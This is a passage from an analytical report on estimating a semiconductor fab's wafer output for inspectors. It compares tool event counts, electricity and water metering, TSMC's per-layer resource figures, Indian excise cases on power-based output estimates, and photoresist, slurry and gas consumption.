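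The fastest feasible rate is the least certain number in the formula. Etch times vary so much with the recipe that inspectors can't look up one rate for all etchers. The SemiWiki contributor mentions etches for 3D memory chips that take an hour per wafer. Wang and Tong's method takes the average time on the fastest of several identical tools as the theoretical time, and updates it regularly. This helps a manager find slow machines, but that time is only the best performance so far, and an inspector needs a time that no process could beat.

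A fab can often shorten a process by etching harder, depositing a thinner film or cleaning the chamber less often, though perhaps with lower yield. The 10 percent change considered earlier would add about 70,000 wafers to the etch limit, more than three times the smallest excess that a meter with a 1 percent error could reliably detect in a year. Inspectors would have some reason to doubt the figure of 90 wafer-steps an hour from the start, because the fab has enough scanners for 840,000 wafers a year. Etching that many would require nearly 96 wafer-steps an hour even if the etchers never stopped, and a company would be unlikely to buy etchers that couldn't keep up with its scanners.

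### Counting events instead of hours

Inspectors could avoid having to know how many wafers a tool processes per hour by counting events that occur each time it processes one, such as a wafer entering an etcher. That count stays accurate even if the recipe becomes 10 percent shorter.

| Event | Where inspectors could sense it | Wafers per event | What else causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer transfer | At the tool's loading side in the cleanroom, or in its log | One | Test wafers, wafers returned unprocessed |
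| Load-lock pump-down | At the pump or vacuum line in the subfab | One to a full carrier of 25 | Maintenance, leak checks |
| Plasma ignition | At the radio-frequency power supply or its cable, often in the subfab | Usually one or two, but a step may need several ignitions | Cleaning and conditioning the chamber |
| Polishing cycle | At the power cable, slurry line or drain below the tool | One, but a wafer may need several cycles | Conditioning the pads, test wafers |

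There seems to be no published test of counting pump-downs, ignitions or polishing cycles from the subfab, so those entries are based on where the equipment usually sits. Cleaning tools would be similar to polishers, and inspectors could look for bursts of flow in their drains. The number of wafers per burst would depend on the machine, since some clean one wafer at a time and others dip dozens together.

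Ignitions look like the most practical of the subfab counts, since each plasma chamber has its own power supplies. The industry already tracks something similar. SEMI has added measures of work to E10, including the hours a radio-frequency generator has run. Those hours exclude the time a tool spends moving wafers, but they still depend on the recipe. To convert ignitions to wafers, inspectors would need to know how many ignitions each recipe uses and how many wafers share a chamber. The deposition tools in Wang and Tong's case study process two wafers at a time in each chamber.

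Wafer transfers give the clearest count, but a sensor for them has to be inside the cleanroom. The fab's software already has this information. SEMI (2019) describes a large fab where 4,000 tools report 360,000 changes of recipe step every minute, or 90 per tool. Inspectors would still need to know which records were left out, because companies define their throughput figures differently. One measure described in Semiconductor Digest includes rework and engineering wafers but excludes test runs, so it would be lower than the count from a sensor that hasn't been tampered with.

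Signals that tools send to the subfab would be easier to reach. SEMI's 2018 article says fabs used to have no good way to know when tools and their support equipment were not running a process. The newer E175 standard lets a tool signal its pumps and gas-treatment units to save energy when the tool has no wafers to process. Inspectors could record that signal without entering the cleanroom, but it comes from the tool's own software, which the fab controls. The patent *Power management system for a semiconductor processing facility* describes a system that also relies on the tools, polling each one for its state.

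Estimating output from event counts also requires a figure for steps per wafer, which a fab can change. At 100 etch steps per wafer, the hypothetical fab's declared output takes 60 million transfers a year. If the fab combined five pairs of etch steps, so that the wafer stayed in the tool between them, 60 million transfers would be enough for about 632,000 wafers. Scanner counts have the same weakness because passes per wafer can also change, but there are only 38 scanners to equip, compared with 310 tools in the four groups.

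Inspectors could check for changes by dividing the tools' busy hours by their wafer transfers. For the etchers, 700,000 busy hours divided by 60 million transfers is about 42 seconds per wafer-step. If the fab shortened its recipes by 10 percent, the average would fall to about 38 seconds, which the inspectors should notice. If the fab instead suppressed 1 percent of the transfers to hide 6,000 wafers, the average would rise by only about 0.4 seconds, which an ordinary change in how often the tools switch recipes could also cause.

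## Inferring output from electricity use

Electricity is probably the easiest of a fab's inputs to meter. It arrives through a few large cables, the power company already measures it for billing, and inspectors could read the meter without entering the building. Converting kilowatt-hours into wafers is much harder, because a fab draws a large part of its power whether or not it is making anything.

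Inspectors could measure electricity use at three levels. A site meter records everything the plant takes from the grid, submeters record groups of tools, such as all the etchers, and a sensor on a single cable records one machine. Meters closer to the tools pick up less unrelated load, but more of them are needed, and each sensor would need protecting. The hypothetical fab has 38 scanners and 310 tools in the four groups considered earlier.

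### Where the power goes

Semiconductor Engineering's *Saving Energy In The Fab* gives a breakdown by Andreas Neuber of Applied Materials and his colleagues. Process tools use 44 percent of a fab's energy. Equipment that serves the tools directly, such as vacuum pumps and gas-treatment units, uses 40 percent. Infrastructure such as ventilation and the ultrapure water plant uses 17 percent (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding). Older surveys by ISMI, an industry consortium, put process equipment at 40 to 50 percent, but they included vacuum pumps, which Neuber counts separately. According to Semiconductor Digest's *Strategies for energy reduction in semiconductor manufacturing* (2008), ISMI attributed 70 to 90 percent of that equipment's power to heating and vacuum pumps.

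In his 2008 MIT thesis, Branham measured energy use at an Analog Devices fab, both for the whole plant and for individual machines. Semiconductor Engineering reports his finding that most pumps, purge gases and bath heaters run all the time, even when the tool has no wafer in it. Fabs keep them running because the next batch may be about to arrive, and a chamber that has cooled or lost its vacuum may spoil it. TSMC even heated its backup gas-treatment units to between 700 and 1,000°C so that they could take over at once if the main unit failed.

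### A fixed part and a variable part

In the simplest model, a fab's electricity use *E* over some period is:

*E = F + vQ*

*F* is the fixed part, *Q* is the number of wafers, and *v* is the extra electricity that each wafer needs. If *f* is the fixed share of consumption at normal output, then:

*percentage change in output = percentage change in electricity ÷ (1 − f)*

According to an industry rule of thumb, about 70 percent of a fab's electricity use does not vary with output, so a 2 percent change in electricity use corresponds to a 6.7 percent change in output. A hot summer could also raise consumption by 2 percent by making the chillers work harder, and the two increases would look the same on a site meter.

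The fixed share of a fab's electricity use depends partly on how it is defined. *Global virtual factory simulation for energy efficiency* (2023) describes the cleanroom, ventilation and chillers as the fixed part, which it says is the larger one, and counts every machine that is switched on as variable, even if it is waiting for wafers. That definition suits a manager, who can switch machines off, but for an inspector the power drawn by waiting machines belongs in the fixed part because it doesn't depend on how many wafers the fab makes.

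Neuber's breakdown can be used to estimate how much submeters would help. Suppose that 70 percent of the whole site's consumption is fixed, and that the infrastructure and supporting equipment are entirely fixed:

| What the meter covers | Share of the site's electricity | Fixed share of that | Output change matching a 2 percent change in the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole site | 100 percent | 70 percent | 6.7 percent |
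| Process tools and their support | 83 percent | 64 percent | 5.5 percent |
| Process tools alone | 44 percent | 32 percent | 2.9 percent |

Leaving out the infrastructure improves the estimate only slightly. Most of the gain comes from separating the tools from their pumps, and even that gain is uncertain because some tools draw nearly as much power idle as they do working. Submeters would also show where consumption changed. EPRI, a research institute whose members are electric utilities, found that thin films, dry etch, thermal processing and patterning used significant amounts of the process tools' electricity, so those four areas would be the obvious places to install submeters first.

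### TSMC's electricity per layer, 2021 to 2025

TSMC publishes its electricity use per wafer-mask layer, which is one mask layer printed on one 300 mm wafer. The first two columns of figures below come from TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report*. Dividing total electricity use by electricity use per layer gives the company's approximate output in wafer-mask layers.

| Year | Electricity used, GWh | kWh per wafer-mask layer | Output, million wafer-mask layers |
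|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18,080 | 25.9 | 698 |
| 2022 | 21,080 | 27.7 | 761 |
| 2023 | 23,220 | 40.5 | 573 |
| 2024 | 25,550 | 37.1 | 689 |
| 2025 | 28,770 | 34.7 | 829 |

TSMC also reports its emissions from purchased electricity, in total and per layer. Dividing those gives the same output figures to within 3 percent.

In 2023, TSMC used 10 percent more electricity than the year before but printed 25 percent fewer layers. Inspectors applying the 2022 figure of 27.7 kWh per layer to the 2023 electricity total would have estimated 838 million layers, 46 percent too many. A straight line through the two years slopes downward, wrongly implying that printing more layers uses less electricity.

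The model helps to separate two causes of the increase in electricity use per layer. One is that a fixed load was spread over fewer layers. If 70 percent of the 2022 consumption was fixed, a 25 percent drop in output would have raised the figure per layer from 27.7 to about 34 kWh, which accounts for half of the actual increase. Even if all of the consumption had been fixed, the figure would have reached only 36.8 kWh. The other cause, which added at least 3.7 kWh, was most likely the new buildings and tools and the 3 nm process that TSMC was bringing into production.

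TSMC's carbon accounts support this explanation. Between 2023 and 2025, the carbon footprint of its products fell by 46.5 percent at fabs running 7 nm and newer processes but by only 8.8 percent at older fabs. Some of that fall came from renewable electricity, so these figures overstate the change in energy use.

The company also tracks the energy efficiency of individual processes, measured as layers per kWh relative to a process's first year of volume production. Its 3 nm process was 1.5 times as efficient in its second year as in its first, so inspectors who kept using the first-year figure would have underestimated second-year output by a third. The 5 nm process reached 1.8 times its starting efficiency but was back at its starting level in one later year. The process hadn't changed enough to explain that, so the most likely cause is low output, perhaps in 2023.

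An old conversion factor can overestimate or underestimate output. The 2022 factor would have led inspectors to suspect an honest company in 2023. The 2023 factor would have given 710 million layers for 2025 instead of 829 million, and a cheating company could have hidden the other 119 million.

### Comparing one fab with another

If inspectors had no reliable history for a fab, they might borrow a conversion factor from similar plants. *Analysis of Energy Consumption in Fabs* (Pillai, 2011) uses 27 observations that ISMI collected from its member companies in 1997, 2007 and 2011. It measures output as wafer area multiplied by the average number of mask layers. The least efficient fab used more than five times as much energy per unit of output as the most efficient.

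In Pillai's first fit, energy use per unit was 26 percent lower for each doubling of output, and output alone explained about three quarters of the variation. However, the larger fabs also tended to run newer processes. When he added minimum feature size as a measure of technology, the saving per doubling fell to about 18 percent and was significant only at the 10 percent level. He concluded that the data covered too few fabs to separate the two effects.

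Taken at face value, the first fit means that a 2 percent difference in electricity between two fabs goes with a 3.6 percent difference in output, well below the model's 6.7 percent. The fit compares different plants, while the model describes changes within one plant. A fab with twice the output usually has a larger cleanroom and more pumps, so load that is fixed within one plant varies between plants. Inspectors need to know how one plant's consumption changes with its own output, but Pillai could not follow a single plant over time because the survey hid the fabs' identities.

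Electricity use per unit of wafer area also varies widely between products. Branham's fab, which made micromachined parts, used 1.53 kWh per square centimetre of wafer. Semiconductor Engineering gives the equivalent of 1.33 kWh for the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC in 2015. The hypothetical fab would use about 3.9 kWh at TSMC's 2025 average, because each of its wafers goes through 80 layers.

### Steel furnaces in Indian courts

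Indian tax officials have tried to infer factories' output from their electricity bills, and judges have examined their reasoning. Central excise was a duty on what a factory produced, so a factory that hid output paid less tax. Many of the disputes concern small steelworks that melt scrap and sponge iron (iron made from ore without melting it) in electric induction furnaces and cast the metal into ingots.

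The best-known case is R.A. Castings. The officials relied on a report by N. K. Batra, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur, who estimated that ingot production requires 555 to 1,046 kWh per tonne. According to extracts of the tribunal's order on TaxTMI (2008), a legal database, R.A. Castings had used 2,072 to 2,443 kWh per declared tonne. The officials took Batra's highest figure as the norm and treated the excess as proof of hidden production, which implied that the company had made at least twice what it declared. They demanded 27.8 million rupees in duty and an equal penalty.

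The officials' result depended almost entirely on the choice of norm. A committee set up by the Ministry of Steel had given a norm of 1,800 kWh per tonne. The government's representative pointed out that the tribunal had accepted 851 in an earlier case, and a later survey by a national steel institute put the practical requirement at 1,427.

| Norm, kWh per tonne | Where it came from | Output implied for R.A. Castings, relative to its declaration |
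|---|---|---|
| 555 | Batra's lowest figure | 3.7 to 4.4 times |
| 851 | An earlier case | 2.4 to 2.9 times |
| 1,046 | Batra's highest figure | 2.0 to 2.3 times |
| 1,427 | The later survey | 1.5 to 1.7 times |
| 1,800 | The ministry's committee | 1.2 to 1.4 times |

Kamakhya Steels, a second company in the same case, had used 1,287 to 1,367 kWh per tonne declared. Batra's highest figure implies that it had hidden extra output equal to a quarter or more of what it declared, while the committee's figure implies that it had made about a quarter less than it declared.

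The tribunal set the demands aside. According to further extracts on Tax Management India (2008), it objected mainly that the officials had applied Batra's norm "blindly" without studying why these factories used so much power. They had run no test melts there, and they had not formally set a norm and notified the manufacturers, as the rules required. The tribunal also noted that consumption varies between factories, from day to day, and between batches on the same day. The companies had also argued that Batra's report covered only the furnace and ignored the factory's other loads, which are comparable to a fab's pumps and chillers.

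In *Commissioner Of Central Excise v. R.A. Castings Private Limited* (2010), the Allahabad High Court found that the evidence supported the tribunal's findings and dismissed the government's appeals. The Supreme Court rejected a further petition in January 2011, according to a later order on the legal database Indian Kanoon. Electricity use per tonne can also vary within a single factory. Officials who examined one in 2006 found that its use had ranged from 1,160 to 2,019 kWh per tonne within one financial year, according to a separate order on Indian Kanoon.

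Officials kept bringing such cases and losing them when electricity was their main evidence. In CESTAT (2019), an order of the same national tribunal, the company Bhuwalka had told tax authorities that it needed 500 kWh per tonne but later used far more. The tribunal still rejected the demand, noting that officials had shown neither unrecorded spending on production nor secret deliveries. It cited the steel institute's survey, in which 19 of 42 furnaces used more than 1,500 kWh per tonne. TaxGuru's *Clandestine Removal Cannot Be Proved Solely as Power Consumption Was Higher* (2026) reports a similar outcome in the Karnataka High Court, where the manufacturer objected that nobody had run trial production at its plant.

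The Supreme Court of India did accept an estimate of output based on electricity use in *M/S. Triveni Rubber And Plastics vs Collector Of Central Excise, Cochin* (1993). Officials had searched a factory that made rubber for tyre treads and found that 5,807 kg had left without being recorded. The managing partner admitted that the firm had falsified its accounts to stay below a tax threshold. To estimate the hidden output, the officials calculated how much electricity the factory had used per kilogram in its first eight months and applied that ratio to the disputed years. The firm objected that its meter had been running backwards during those eight months, but the judges rejected this because the meter had recorded consumption, which they said it could not have done if it were running backwards.

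Unlike in R.A. Castings, the officials in Triveni already had other evidence of hidden production and needed electricity data only to estimate its size. They also took the conversion factor, the electricity used per unit of output, from the factory itself. The base period was still a weak point, because its production figures came from a firm that later admitted to false accounts. If the firm had also under-recorded production in those months, the conversion factor would have been too high and the estimate of hidden output too low.

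Inspectors under a chip agreement may not have to meet a court's standard of proof, since a suspicious reading could lead to a closer look. But they would need a conversion factor measured at the fab itself while they were watching. It helped Bhuwalka that his lawyer could argue nobody could secretly move 33,000 tonnes of steel, but that argument would not apply to a fab, because 33,000 wafers weigh a little over four tonnes.

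### What 1.67 terawatt-hours would show

The hypothetical fab prints 80 layers on each of 600,000 wafers a year, or 48 million wafer-mask layers, counting each exposure pass as a layer. At TSMC's 2025 average of 34.7 kWh per layer, it uses about 1.67 terawatt-hours a year, an average draw of 190 megawatts. In 2018 SEMI put the largest fabs at about 100 megawatts, so this is a big plant even by recent standards.

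Suppose inspectors know only the 1.67 TWh and TSMC's five annual averages:

| Conversion factor | Wafers a year |
|---|---|
| 40.5 kWh per layer (2023) | 514,000 |
| 37.1 (2024) | 561,000 |
| 34.7 (2025) | 600,000 |
| 27.7 (2022) | 752,000 |
| 25.9 (2021) | 804,000 |

The upper bound is 804,000 wafers, about a third more than the fab declares and close to the 840,000 that its scanners could handle. This range may be too narrow, because TSMC's averages combine many plants and processes, and a single fab could fall outside them.

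Inspectors who calibrated the model on the fab would estimate its output more accurately. With 70 percent of consumption fixed, each extra wafer adds about 830 kWh, or 30 percent of the average 2,776 kWh per wafer. Going from the declared 600,000 wafers to the full 840,000 would then raise electricity use by only 12 percent. The 240 wafers that yield 10,000 chips would raise it by 0.012 percent.

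If weather and other disturbances leave an unexplained variation of 2 percent in each month's reading, and the inspectors' figure for the fixed load is off by 1 percent of the year's electricity, the total error for the year is about 1.2 percent of the electricity, as in the earlier example with errors of the same size. Dividing by 0.3, the share of the load that varies with output, gives an error of 3.8 percent of output. By the alarm test used earlier, the smallest excess that inspectors would reliably detect is about 76,000 wafers a year, nearly four times the figure for a meter with a 1 percent error in output. If 80 percent of the load is fixed instead of 70, it rises to about 114,000.

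The estimate of the fixed load is also likely to go out of date. In 2025 TSMC raised its target for electricity savings from 1.2 to 1.5 percent a year. If the hypothetical fab saved 1.5 percent without the inspectors' knowledge, it could use the electricity to make 30,000 extra wafers with no change on the site meter. Some savings have no visible effect on production. For example, TSMC now keeps its backup gas-treatment units in sleep mode while the main units are working normally, which saves 85 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year across 2,444 units, or about 4 kilowatts each.

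A fab could also reduce its metered consumption by using another source of energy. SEMI notes that some fabs have built their own power plants, and in the Bhuwalka case the company objected that officials had ignored its diesel generators. At TSMC's Arizona fab, a solar system over the car park has a peak output of 14.6 megawatts. Assuming it averages a fifth of that, it generates about 26 GWh a year, enough for the variable consumption of nearly 31,000 wafers. A fab could also lower the reading by switching some of its heating from electricity to natural gas, which supplies about 7 percent of TSMC's energy. Inspectors would have to meter every source, including any generator that the fab describes as emergency backup.

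### Reading a single tool's power draw

Inspectors can avoid most of the fixed-load problem by metering one tool and counting changes in its load signature, the pattern of its power draw over time. An etcher's draw rises when the plasma ignites and falls when the step ends, so each rise and fall marks a wafer being processed, or a known fraction of one.

Suppose an etcher draws 40 kilowatts when idle and 50 while processing, and processes 80 percent of the time. Its average draw is 48 kilowatts. If the fab fits more efficient pumps that cut both figures by 1 kilowatt, the average falls to 47. Inspectors still using the old figures would conclude that the tool was processing only 70 percent of the time, and would miss an eighth of its processing. A count of the 10-kilowatt steps in its draw would be unaffected, because processing would still add 10 kilowatts.

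The steps in power draw are clearer for some tools than for others. ISMI's measurements from 2000 showed that for some processes the draw hardly changed between idling and processing. Equipment suppliers have since developed low-power modes that widen the gap. One, which ISMI tested in 2006, slows a vacuum pump while its tool waits. The SEMI standard E167 specifies how the factory's software tells a tool how long it will be idle, so that the tool can power down. But adoption has been slow. Ma (2025), in *Discussion on Energy-Saving Design of Semiconductor Equipment Based on SEMI S23*, drew on 150 field measurement reports and found that many tools still have no sleep mode and wait in a high-energy standby state.

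The S23 standard would give inspectors a common way to measure tools. It specifies how to record a tool's electricity, cooling water, exhaust and gases and convert them all into equivalent kilowatt-hours. In Ma's reports, electricity made up 60 to 90 percent of the total. An S23 figure is therefore higher than the reading from a sensor on the tool's power cable, and inspectors who used it as the baseline for sensor readings would start from too high a number.

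It would be cheaper to put one meter on a cable that feeds many tools and work out which tool caused each change. Engineers call this load disaggregation. It works by matching the size and shape of each jump to a known machine, and it becomes harder as more jumps coincide. The hypothetical fab's 100 etchers do 60 million wafer-steps a year, so each one starts a step about every 53 seconds. If each step causes one rise and one fall, at random times, and the meter takes one reading a second:

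| Etchers on the meter | Changes in draw | Changes that share their second with another |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One every 26 seconds | 4 percent |
| 10 | One every 2.6 seconds | 32 percent |
| 100 | About four a second | 98 percent |

A faster meter could separate changes that happen close together, but each change would also have to be detectable against the rest of the load. A 10-kilowatt change is one part in 19,000 of the load at the site's main supply. Disaggregation might therefore work for a few tools on one cable but hardly at all for a whole fab. Real etch recipes make it harder because a single recipe step can ignite the plasma several times.

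EUV scanners are the most attractive tools to meter this way because they are few and use a lot of power. If each draws 1.2 megawatts (assumed), the fab's nine scanners use about 95 GWh a year. Hardly any of that reaches the wafers as light, so total consumption is a poor measure of the number of passes.

TSMC has recently changed how these scanners draw power through its EUV Dynamic Energy Saving Program, which it began developing with equipment suppliers in 2024. TSMC says the programme cuts a scanner's instantaneous draw by 44 percent and saves about 8 percent of its yearly energy without reducing output. The fab's automation system controls the saving according to production needs. If the 44 percent cut applies only while the scanner is waiting for wafers, an 8 percent saving would mean it waits about 18 percent of the time, which is plausible. This is a guess about how the programme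 works, because TSMC doesn't publish the draw in each state.

If the guess is right, the programme makes counting easier, because the difference in power draw between working and waiting becomes much larger. It also makes any signature recorded before the change obsolete and changes the site's electricity use. In the hypothetical fab, an 8 percent saving on nine scanners is about 7.6 GWh a year, equal to the variable consumption of about 9,000 wafers.

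Such changes are becoming routine. TSMC started installing the system at three fabs in September 2025 and planned to have it on all its EUV machines by the end of that year. TrendForce reports that the second phase of its Arizona fab will have to include it, and TSMC is considering similar functions for DUV scanners and other tools. Inspectors would have to learn each new signature by comparing it with wafers they had counted themselves. An EUV scanner in the hypothetical fab makes about 2,700 passes a day, so if a count were 1 percent low, one day's comparison would show about 27 missing wafers.

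The fab would decide when to install an update, and the count would be unreliable until the inspectors finished the comparison. One scanner needs only 16 hours to print the EUV layers of the 240 wafers that yield 10,000 chips.

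## Inferring output from water, gas and chemical use

Much of a fab's electricity use continues when no wafers are moving, but its use of some other supplies nearly stops. Coaters, for example, use photoresist mainly when they have wafers to coat. Inspectors could meter such supplies inside the fab or ask suppliers how much they deliver.

How closely a consumable follows output depends on when the fab uses it:

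| When the fab uses it | Consumables | What changes the amount without changing output |
|---|---|---|
| Each time a tool treats a wafer | Photoresist, developer, polishing slurry | The volume dispensed per wafer |
| Each time a chamber runs a process | Etch and deposition gases, chamber-cleaning gas | Recipes, and the number of wafers between cleanings |
| Mostly by the hour | Rinse water, nitrogen, scrubber water, hydrogen for EUV scanners | The number of tools switched on |

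Cleaning tools keep some ultrapure water flowing while they wait, because bacteria grow in standing water. Scrubbers need water as long as there may be exhaust to treat, and EUV scanners need hydrogen to protect their mirrors from tin. Nitrogen keeps air and moisture out of idle equipment, so inspectors would mostly learn from a nitrogen meter how many tools were switched on.

### Where a water meter would sit

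A fab takes water from the city main and sometimes from wells or a wastewater recycling plant. An on-site plant removes nearly all impurities from some of this water. The resulting ultrapure water goes to the tools, where it mainly rinses wafers. The used water leaves through separate drains according to what it contains. TSMC sorts its wastewater into 39 streams, recycles what it can, and treats the rest before discharging it. Some of the recycled water goes to cooling towers and exhaust scrubbers, which don't need ultrapure water.

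Inspectors could put a meter at several points on this route:

| Position of the meter | What it would record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| City main | The whole site's intake | Includes cooling towers and offices, and misses other sources |
| Outlet of the purification plant | Ultrapure water for all the tools | Includes the flow through waiting tools |
| Branch pipe to the polishers or cleaning tools | Water for one group of tools | Changes with rinse times |
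| Drain for copper polishing | Waste from polishing the copper wiring | Misses every other kind of step |

The drain meter is possible because TSMC already collects copper-bearing polishing waste separately. It would exclude the cooling towers, which evaporate a lot of water. In 2025 TSMC took in about 150 million cubic metres of tap and reclaimed water and discharged 98 million. Most of the remaining third presumably evaporated, in amounts that depend on the weather and the fab's heat load.

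Recycling also weakens the link between intake and output. TSMC recycled 319 million cubic metres in 2025, more than twice its intake. If fresh and recycled water together meet a fixed need, raising the recycled share by one percentage point would cut intake by about 3 percent. In the hypothetical fab, that would free enough water for about 19,000 extra wafers.

### TSMC's water use per layer

TSMC reports its tap water use per wafer-mask layer, as it does for electricity. At the 2025 figure, the hypothetical fab would use about 12.3 cubic metres per wafer, or 7.36 million cubic metres a year. The last column shows how many wafers inspectors would infer from that volume using each year's figure.

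| Year | Tap water, million cubic metres | Litres per wafer-mask layer | Wafers inferred from 7.36 million cubic metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 82.8 | 119.9 | 767,000 |
| 2022 | 104.6 | 137.3 | 670,000 |
| 2023 | 101.0 | 176.4 | 521,000 |
| 2024 | 109.2 | 161.0 | 571,000 |
| 2025 | 127.1 | 153.3 | 600,000 |

TSMC printed about 25 percent fewer layers in 2023 than in 2022, but its tap water use fell by only 3 percent. Inspectors who estimated 2023 output from the 2022 water use per layer would have overestimated it by 28 percent. The same calculation with electricity would have given an error of 46 percent, so water was the better guide that year, though still a poor one.

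TSMC has attributed its missed water targets to two conditions, both of which would mislead an inspector inferring output from water use. In 2024 its water use per layer was 14.3 percent above the 2010 level, against a target of 2.7 percent below it. TSMC blamed the economic cycle, saying its capacity utilisation had not yet stabilised in the first half of the year. In 2025 water use per layer was still 8.8 percent above the 2010 level, which TSMC blamed on new fabs that were qualifying their tools before production. Those fabs took about 20 percent of its tap water, and without them the figure would have been 122.3 litres per layer. A fab could exploit this by claiming that a building was still qualifying its tools when it was making wafers.

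Individual plants vary much more than the company average. TSMC's *Alliance for Water Stewardship (AWS) Report* compares each fab's water use per layer in 2025 with a base year, which for most of its newer fabs is the first year of mass production. Water use per layer was 65.2 percent lower at Fab 14B and 45.7 percent lower at Fab 15B, but 34 percent higher at Fab 12B and 51 percent higher at Fab 14 Phase 7. It had hardly changed at Fab 15A. For the two Tainan fabs, 14B and 14 Phase 7, inspectors who still used the base-year figures would estimate output at about a third and one and a half times the actual level, respectively.

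Some of the large falls probably come from the choice of base year, since a fab makes few wafers in its first year and so uses more water per wafer. That can't explain the increases. Inspectors would need to recalibrate each building regularly and couldn't rely on a factor from a neighbouring building.

TSMC's figures also leave out reclaimed water, which replaced 18 percent of the tap water at its Taiwanese fabs in 2025. Including reclaimed water would raise the 2025 figure from 153 to about 181 litres per layer. A reclamation plant is due to supply Fab 22 with 25,500 cubic metres a day from 2026, or 9.3 million a year. That is more than the hypothetical fab's whole intake, so metering only the city main could miss most of a fab's water. Fabs that draw groundwater would need a meter on every well.

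### Photoresist

The coater dispenses resist from a nozzle onto the spinning wafer, and the rotation spreads the liquid outwards. Nearly all of it evaporates or flies off the edge. A dried film 40 nm thick on a 300 mm wafer contains only about 0.003 ml of material.

Fabs therefore dispense far more resist than the film contains, and they have cut the volume repeatedly. Peterson's older teaching slides, from a US research centre on cleaner chipmaking, give about 5 ml for a 200 mm wafer. Li, Lehmann and Greene (2005), in *Evaluation of photo resist coating performance of small dispense nozzle size*, tested six resists and got acceptable coatings with 0.4 to 0.5 ml of the thinner liquids and 0.9 to 1.0 ml of the thicker ones. Couteau, Lindauer and colleagues (2011), in *Lithography cost savings through resist reduction and monitoring program*, described ways to cut the dispensed volume by up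 to 60 percent at the chipmaker Spansion.

In a more recent TSMC patent, *Method and Apparatus for Coating Photo Resist over a Substrate*, Feng, Lee and colleagues (2023) claim an even coating on a 300 mm wafer from 0.35 to 0.65 ml of resist. They wanted to save money, because EUV resist costs much more than DUV resist. Their method changes the wafer's spin speed at least four times while the resist is flowing. A fab could adopt this method in software, and the patent mentions sending the recipe from a server to many coaters at once.

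These savings have a limit. In one of the patent's tests, 0.4 ml of resist worked and 0.3 ml failed, and in another, 0.5 ml worked and 0.4 ml failed. Too little resist leaves bare or uneven patches, and the fab has to strip the wafer and coat it again.

Suppose the hypothetical fab dispenses 0.5 ml for each coating. Leaving out rework and test wafers:

*80 coatings × 0.5 ml = 40 ml per wafer*

*40 ml × 600,000 wafers = 24,000 litres a year*

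If the fab secretly cut the dispense by 10 percent, to 0.45 ml, the same 24,000 litres would coat about 667,000 wafers. The cut would hide 67,000 wafers, or 2.8 million working chips. Engineers have already reported savings well above 10 percent. If inspectors knew only that the dispense was at least 0.35 ml, their upper bound would be 857,000 wafers, more than the scanners could expose.

Measuring the dispensed volume accurately would improve the estimate. SUSS MicroTec's *High Precision Dispense System* advertises an accuracy of 2 percent. If every coater were off by that much in the same direction, the estimate would be off by 12,000 wafers a year.

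Counting resist dispenses would be better still, because each pass needs one coating whatever its volume. Fabs already have equipment that could do this. Shiraishi's *Confirmation Tools*, an application note from the equipment supplier Entegris, describes a pump that measures each dispense twice, once from its motor's movement and once with a flow sensor, and records how much liquid it vents. Fabs have a commercial reason to keep this data accurate. Couteau and colleagues point out that a fab can recoat a wafer if it notices a bad coating at the nozzle, but must scrap the wafer if it finds the problem only after lithography.

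Inspectors would have to know which nozzles dispense resist, because the same machine applies other liquids, such as the coatings that go under the resist. They would also have to exclude the resist discharged between wafers to keep the nozzles clean. A separate flow sensor on each resist line would let them count dispenses without relying on the pump's software. Since the coater feeds wafers directly into the scanner, its count should match the scanner's count of wafer exchanges, and a fab that suppressed one count would have to suppress the other.

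Lam Research, an American equipment maker, sells a newer process called dry resist, which deposits resist as a vapour instead of a liquid. In imec's *Lam Research Unveils Technology Breakthrough for EUV Lithography*, Lam claims that the process uses five to ten times less raw material. De Silva, Haider and colleagues (2024) used Lam's resist in a process that also develops the pattern with vapour, so neither step needs organic solvents. If the hypothetical fab secretly moved its 15 EUV coatings to dry resist, each wafer would need 32.5 ml of liquid instead of 40. The same 24,000 litres would then be enough for about 738,000 wafers. The fab would have to install new deposition tools, which inspectors could see.

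### Developer and slurry

Developer use follows the number of passes much as resist use does. Most fabs use a solution of tetramethylammonium hydroxide (TMAH), which they can recover. In 2024 TSMC and its suppliers purified used TMAH well enough to return it to production. Such recycling would reduce deliveries of new developer without any change in output, but a flow meter at the tool would still record every use.

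If each polishing step uses 200 ml of slurry and a wafer has 20 such steps (both assumed), the hypothetical fab uses 2.4 million litres of slurry a year, a hundred times as much as its resist. Engineers can turn down the slurry flow, as they can with resist, and a 10 percent cut would again hide about 67,000 wafers. Slurry use also reflects only the polishing steps, and the fab may need fewer of them if it changes its process.

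Polishing slurry leaves more evidence because its abrasive particles end up in the wastewater. TSMC recovers silicon and aluminium oxides from its polishing waste. Inspectors could compare the weight of these solids with the fab's reported slurry purchases, which would expose unrecorded purchases unless the fab also hid the solids.

### Process gases

Etchers and deposition tools take in gas while a process runs. Inspectors could meter the gas line to each group of tools or weigh the cylinders. They would then need to know how much gas each wafer takes, which varies with the recipe.

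US environmental rules offer some evidence of how closely gas use follows the number of wafers processed. Fabs must report their emissions of fluorinated greenhouse gases, which requires them to divide each gas among the processes that use it. Federal regulations (eCFR, *Monitoring and QA/QC requirements*) allow a fab to do this with a model based on a measure such as wafer passes or wafer starts. The fab must then compare the model's predicted gas consumption with actual consumption over at least 30 days. For the gas it uses most, the two may differ by up to 20 percent.

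Inspectors would use such a model in reverse, to estimate wafer output from gas use. If the model overstated gas use by the full 20 percent, the hypothetical fab could make 720,000 wafers while inspectors estimated 600,000. The rule allows an error of at most 20 percent, so a good model may be much more accurate. The eCFR rule also requires fabs to report the result of the comparison, so regulators should have figures from real plants.

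The rule also applies when the fab is running at a representative level. In a slow month, tools may use more gas per wafer because they need conditioning after standing idle.

Gas used to clean chambers is a less reliable guide to output than gas used to etch wafers. Deposition leaves a film on the chamber walls as well as on the wafer, and after a set number of wafers the tool cleans the walls with a reactive gas, often nitrogen trifluoride. If a fab cleaned its chambers after every three wafers instead of every two, it could process 50 percent more wafers with the same amount of cleaning gas, although more particles might fall on them.

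The gases a fab uses can also change. In 2025 TSMC worked with suppliers on ways to cut emissions of carbon tetrafluoride from etching and nitrogen trifluoride from deposition, and it planned small trials inside its fabs. If a fab switched to a replacement gas, its metered use of the old gas would fall even if output stayed the same.

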